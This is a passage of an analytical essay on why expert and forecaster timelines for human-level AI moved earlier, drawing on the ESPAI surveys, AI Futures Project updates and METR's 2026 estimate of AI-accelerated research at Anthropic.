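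This makes a run of earlier dates more informative than a run of later ones. Applying the rule to ESPAI requires converting the dates into probabilities for a fixed year. Drawing straight lines between the published points gives HLMI roughly a 35% chance of arriving by 2047 in both the 2016 and 2022 waves. The figure was 50% in 2023 and probably a little under 60% in 2024.

If one person had given those answers, she might have met with surprises that happened to point the same way, or her early answers might have left out things she already had reason to expect. The second explanation is late bias, and it becomes more likely as the run gets longer. If the steps are equal in size, a consistent forecaster is as likely to move down as up, so she would take ten upward steps in a row about once in a thousand times. But ESPAI has only three steps, and the first is close to zero in these terms,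 which leaves two upward steps in a row, and those would happen a quarter of the time.

The two moves to earlier dates may also not reflect independent surprises. If language models account for both, researchers were surprised only once, which does not show that their forecasts are biased.

The revisions are not unusually large either. Over the whole life of a question, the squares of a consistent forecaster's changes in probability should add up, on average, to no more than p(1 − p), where p is the starting probability. With p at 0.35, the limit is about 0.23. The squared changes in respondents' forecasts since 2016 add up to less than 0.03.

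ESPAI averages the forecasts of many people and takes a new sample each time, so its average can follow a predictable trend when news spreads slowly, even if no individual is slow to react. Suppose half of all researchers try a striking new system this year and the other half try it next year. Even if everyone reacts sensibly and at once, the average shifts in the same direction in both years, and an observer who saw the first shift could have predicted the second.

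### Five explanations

Several things could have brought the dates forward, and they should leave different traces.

| Main cause | What should follow |
|---|---|
| New evidence | Dates move soon after surprising results, and most for the tasks those results concern |
| Slow reaction to earlier evidence | Dates lag behind the results, then keep moving the same way |
| Excitement after ChatGPT | Most forecasts about AI shift together after November 2022, and drift back as the novelty fades |
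| A changed sample | People who answer in two waves give much the same date both times |
| A changed reading of the same words | Broad phrases such as "every task" get earlier dates, while precisely described tasks do not |

The timing suggests that something between August 2022 and October 2023 moved the dates earlier, but there are several possible causes. Grace and colleagues list the launch of ChatGPT, two widely publicised open letters about AI safety, and governments starting to discuss regulation. OpenAI also released GPT-4 in that period. Researchers saw new evidence and public excitement in the same few months, so timing alone can't separate their effects.

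The 14-year revision to the HLMI date seems to have been partly a late reaction to earlier progress. GPT-3, the language model that first showed how much could be gained from scale, came out in 2020, and by the summer of 2022 programs were writing usable code and making pictures from descriptions. Researchers who publish at NeurIPS knew about these advances, but their HLMI date had moved only modestly. ChatGPT astonished the public, but it was a more polished relative of GPT-3 and should have been less informative to specialists. If the revision was a response to technical news alone, most of that news must have come from GPT-4, which seems less likely than a delayed reaction.

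The predicted date moved earlier again in 2024, which also fits slow reaction. If respondents had overreacted in 2023, some might have calmed down fourteen months later, and the date would have moved later. This is only mild evidence, because AI companies kept releasing better systems and public attention had not faded.

### What else respondents changed their minds about

If excitement had coloured everything respondents thought about AI, it should show in their other answers. Several of these stayed the same.

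Respondents assessed the argument that AI systems doing nearly all research would speed up technological progress more than tenfold within five years. The median answer was "even chance" in both 2022 and 2023. Respondents also estimated how likely it is that AI will be vastly better than humans at all professions two years and thirty years after HLMI arrives. The median for two years was 10% in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys. The median for thirty years was 50% in 2016 and 60% in 2022 and 2023.

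The survey team also asks respondents whether progress in their own area was faster in the first or second half of their time working in it. The share choosing the second half was 67% in 2016, 56% in 2022 and 60% in 2023. It rose by only four percentage points between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, while the HLMI date moved 13 years earlier.

These results are evidence against a general mood as the explanation for the earlier dates, but they don't rule it out. Medians tend to fall on round numbers, so they can stay the same even when opinion shifts. A researcher could also be excited about how soon HLMI will come without changing her view of what happens afterwards.

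The narrow milestones moved much less than HLMI. Between 2022 and 2023, the 50% dates for the 32 tasks in both surveys moved earlier by an average of one year, and 11 of the 32 moved later, while the date for HLMI moved earlier by 13 years. The difference is smaller in proportion to the remaining wait, because the milestones were much nearer to begin with. For example, if respondents in 2022 expected a task in 2032 and the next sample expected it in 2031, the wait fell from ten years to about seven and a half, or by a quarter. The wait for HLMI fell by a little more than a third.

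The predicted date for one mathematical milestone moved later. In late 2023 respondents expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in 27 years, or around 2050. In the 2024 wave the date was about 2054, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Over the same period the HLMI date moved five years earlier. The two figures for the mathematics problem may have been pooled differently, and a few years is a small difference in a forecast that long. Still, if respondents had become more optimistic about AI in general, they should not have become more doubtful about mathematics. That doubt may have been badly wrong, as Todd reports that AI seems to have solved a Millennium problem in September 2026, though validating the proof could take years.

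### The people who answered twice

The only direct evidence on whether individual researchers changed their minds comes from Zhang and colleagues. In 2019 they wrote to all 352 people from the first wave, received 84 replies, and could match 49 of them to usable answers from 2016. Each person got the same version of the question both times.

The 49 respondents' pooled 50% date for HLMI moved later, from 2062 to 2076. Without news it would have moved to about 2065, so the remaining shift of about 11 years reflects greater scepticism. The difference was not statistically significant in the team's tests, which is unsurprising with so few people. A few respondents who gave much later answers could have produced the whole change.

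The panel members were not typical of the first wave. Only 14% had taken their first degree in Asia, compared with 29% of those who didn't reply, and people educated in Asia tend to expect HLMI sooner. That would make the panel's dates later in both years. It can't easily explain why the dates moved later between the two years, because the same people answered both times.

The new sample in 2019 supports much the same conclusion. Its 50% date was 2060, while the 2058 date from the 2016 answers would have moved to 2061 without any news. But the 2019 event was a little easier, so its date should have been earlier anyway. If anything, researchers had become slightly more cautious.

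Up to late 2019, there is no sign that researchers were moving towards earlier dates, either as individuals or as a field. This is hard to reconcile with the view that the whole series since 2016 reflects steady learning. The panel answered before GPT-3 existed, so its answers are not evidence about the large move after 2022.

Some of the same survey's milestone dates had already moved earlier, including those for assembling LEGO and composing a hit song. The 50% date for an AI writing a *New York Times* bestseller moved from 2059 to 2034, which Zhang and colleagues think may reflect the new language models of 2018 and 2019. The 2019 questionnaire offered shorter periods for the milestones, which probably accounts for part of the difference. But if even half of the 25-year shift reflects a real change in opinion, researchers had noticed what language models could do and changed their forecast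 for novels without changing their forecast for "every task". This plausibly shows a slow reaction, in which people first update their forecasts for the specific things they have seen and update their general forecasts years later.

A changed sample is the weakest of the five explanations for why the predicted dates moved earlier in 2023. Adding venues made almost no difference to the HLMI date. Respondents' time in the field had no significant link to that date either, which counts against the idea that newcomers brought it forward. AI Impacts could settle the matter by surveying the 2023 respondents again and comparing each person's dates, as Zhang's team did.

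### When the words stay the same

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes almost all of that year's questions as identical to those of 2016 and 2022. If a question's wording shifts the predicted date by a fixed number of years, the shift is the same in every survey. Wording can therefore explain why a date is early or late, but it can't directly explain why the date moved between surveys.

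The question's wording may instead multiply the predicted wait. In 2023, respondents who gave probabilities put HLMI twice as far away as those who named years. If that ratio held in every wave, and respondents who name years cut their predicted wait from 25 years to 17, those who give probabilities would cut theirs from 50 to 34. The same change in belief would move one group's forecast by eight years and the other's by 16. In this case, wording can double the size of a shift but can't cause one by itself.

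Researchers may also have come to interpret the question differently. Those who read "unaided machines can accomplish every task" in 2016 may have pictured a robot in a kitchen or a factory, while those who read it in 2023 may have pictured a chatbot and tasks that could be typed into it. If so, the 2023 respondents were forecasting an easier event, so it made sense for them to give an earlier date.

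A shift in what people mean by "task" would explain why HLMI moved further in proportion than the milestones, since "every task" can be read in several ways and "fold laundry" in only one. But the FAOL results don't fit this explanation well. A reader who now thinks of tasks as things to type should still think of nurses and electricians when the question asks about all occupations, so the FAOL date should have moved much less than the HLMI date. Instead, between 2022 and 2023 the wait for HLMI fell by 37% and the wait for FAOL by 35%, and in the next wave they fell by 25% and 20%. The proportions were similar even though the two questions were worded differently and put to different people. The shift in meaning may have contributed to the earlier dates, but it was probably not the main cause.

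The evidence best fits the explanation that researchers learned something real from the systems of 2022 to 2024 and had previously been slow to apply what they knew. Excitement may well have contributed too, but nobody has the data to say how much. If researchers are still reacting slowly, the next survey will probably give an earlier date again, which is a reason to expect HLMI somewhat before 2042. If they overreacted, the correction would be towards later dates.

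### Forecasts outside the survey

Researchers' predicted dates moved later during the late 2010s, a period of rapid progress, before they moved earlier. Zhang and colleagues reviewed 19 surveys going back to 1972 and found that most pooled dates fell between 2035 and 2050. In surveys from 2016 onwards, most fell between 2040 and 2070.

On Metaculus, the forecast date for the "first general AI system" moved earlier by decades in the early 2020s and then somewhat later in 2025. The no-news calculation predicts that the date will move later by up to a year each year, so only a faster move shows that forecasters have become more doubtful.

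The AI Futures Project gives a more detailed record, because the same few people publish new dates every few months and explain them. Its executive director, Daniel Kokotajlo, was the lead author of *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027. The group's dates then moved later. By the end of 2025, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of an "automated coder" by late 2029. A leading AI company has an automated coder once it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

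AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought that date forward to mid-2028, and its subtitle noted that the group had promised to update in both directions. In the comments on *Q1 2026 timelines update* (2026), a copy of the post on the forum GreaterWrong, one reader placed the new dates between the group's original ones and those of late 2025. Forecasts like these can shift by a year after a few hours' more thought. Another commenter compared their own dates with the group's, then corrected the comparison after a second look, adding that their views "aren't that stable on reflection".

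In February 2026, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measured progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their group's scenario, *AI 2027*. By July they had raised the estimate to about 75%. On those measures, the group known for the earliest dates had expected progress to come sooner than it did, while most experts had expected it later.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the group's dates "got slightly shorter" in August. The group had also changed its method. Its earlier model relied on METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete, but nobody knew what length would correspond to an automated coder, or whether any length would. The group now preferred to estimate how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. If programmers work 1.5 times as fast with AI, the gain is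 0.5. The group estimated how often this gain doubles, then extended the trend until the gain was large enough for an automated coder.

### The November 2026 update

In a report published on 5 November 2026, METR estimated that progress inside Anthropic was about twice as fast as in the past, though it would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI.

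Five days later Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, moved their dates much earlier. Their milestone was now a "superhuman AI researcher", reached when a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on a team of the best human researchers without AI. In August Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. In November every author thought it would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028.

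They took METR's figures to mean that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had put the chance of a figure that high by November below 4%. Such an unlikely result suggests that something in the model was wrong, so a large change is reasonable under the rule on revisions. They agree that something was wrong, but could not work out what.

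How far to move depends on how reliable the report is. Simple extensions of recent trends gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. When the authors kept only the runs of their model that matched a pace of 1.7, the 50% date was February 2027. Adding an estimate of 1.2 for May 2026 made it later. The date is fragile because one or two such estimates can change it, particularly when METR's own range runs from 1.3 to 3. The authors published quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors, though they thought it very unlikely that any would undermine their main conclusions.

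Outsiders can't check the central figure. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, and that the company redacted the most important evidence as proprietary. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to say exactly how much.

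The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, thinks forecasters moved their dates in the right direction but too late, and that many were "fixing their failure to update previously". Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their faster internal pace for months, so he asks what people had expected a report from inside Anthropic to show. By the rule on revisions, anyone who thought the report would probably confirm the companies' claims should have made most of their revision before reading it. People who distrusted the claims had more reason to wait, because confirmation from METR was new evidence to them. He also worries that some forecasters have now revised too far, and puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

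Todd describes a similar delay in his own forecasts. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress of the previous year would continue or return to the older trend, so he often chose a figure halfway between the two. The faster trend continued, and his forecasts were too slow. He counts this as a mistake, but choosing the midpoint was sensible if the two trends looked equally likely, and it would have made him too slow about half the time. He also treated a rise in a test score from 10% to 12% as continuing the same trend as a rise from 2% to 4%, when steady progress on the scale he was using meant doubling again, to 20%. He had corrected both errors by the end of 2025, and his later forecasts were more accurate.

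Only the misread scale is late bias in the strict sense, because he could have found that error without waiting for events. ESPAI's respondents probably made both kinds of error, but their answers don't include the reasoning needed to distinguish the two. The AI Futures forecast is published with its reasoning and has a much shorter deadline. It is conditional on companies not deliberately slowing down. If that condition holds and no company has a superhuman AI researcher by January 2028, that will count against the November revision.
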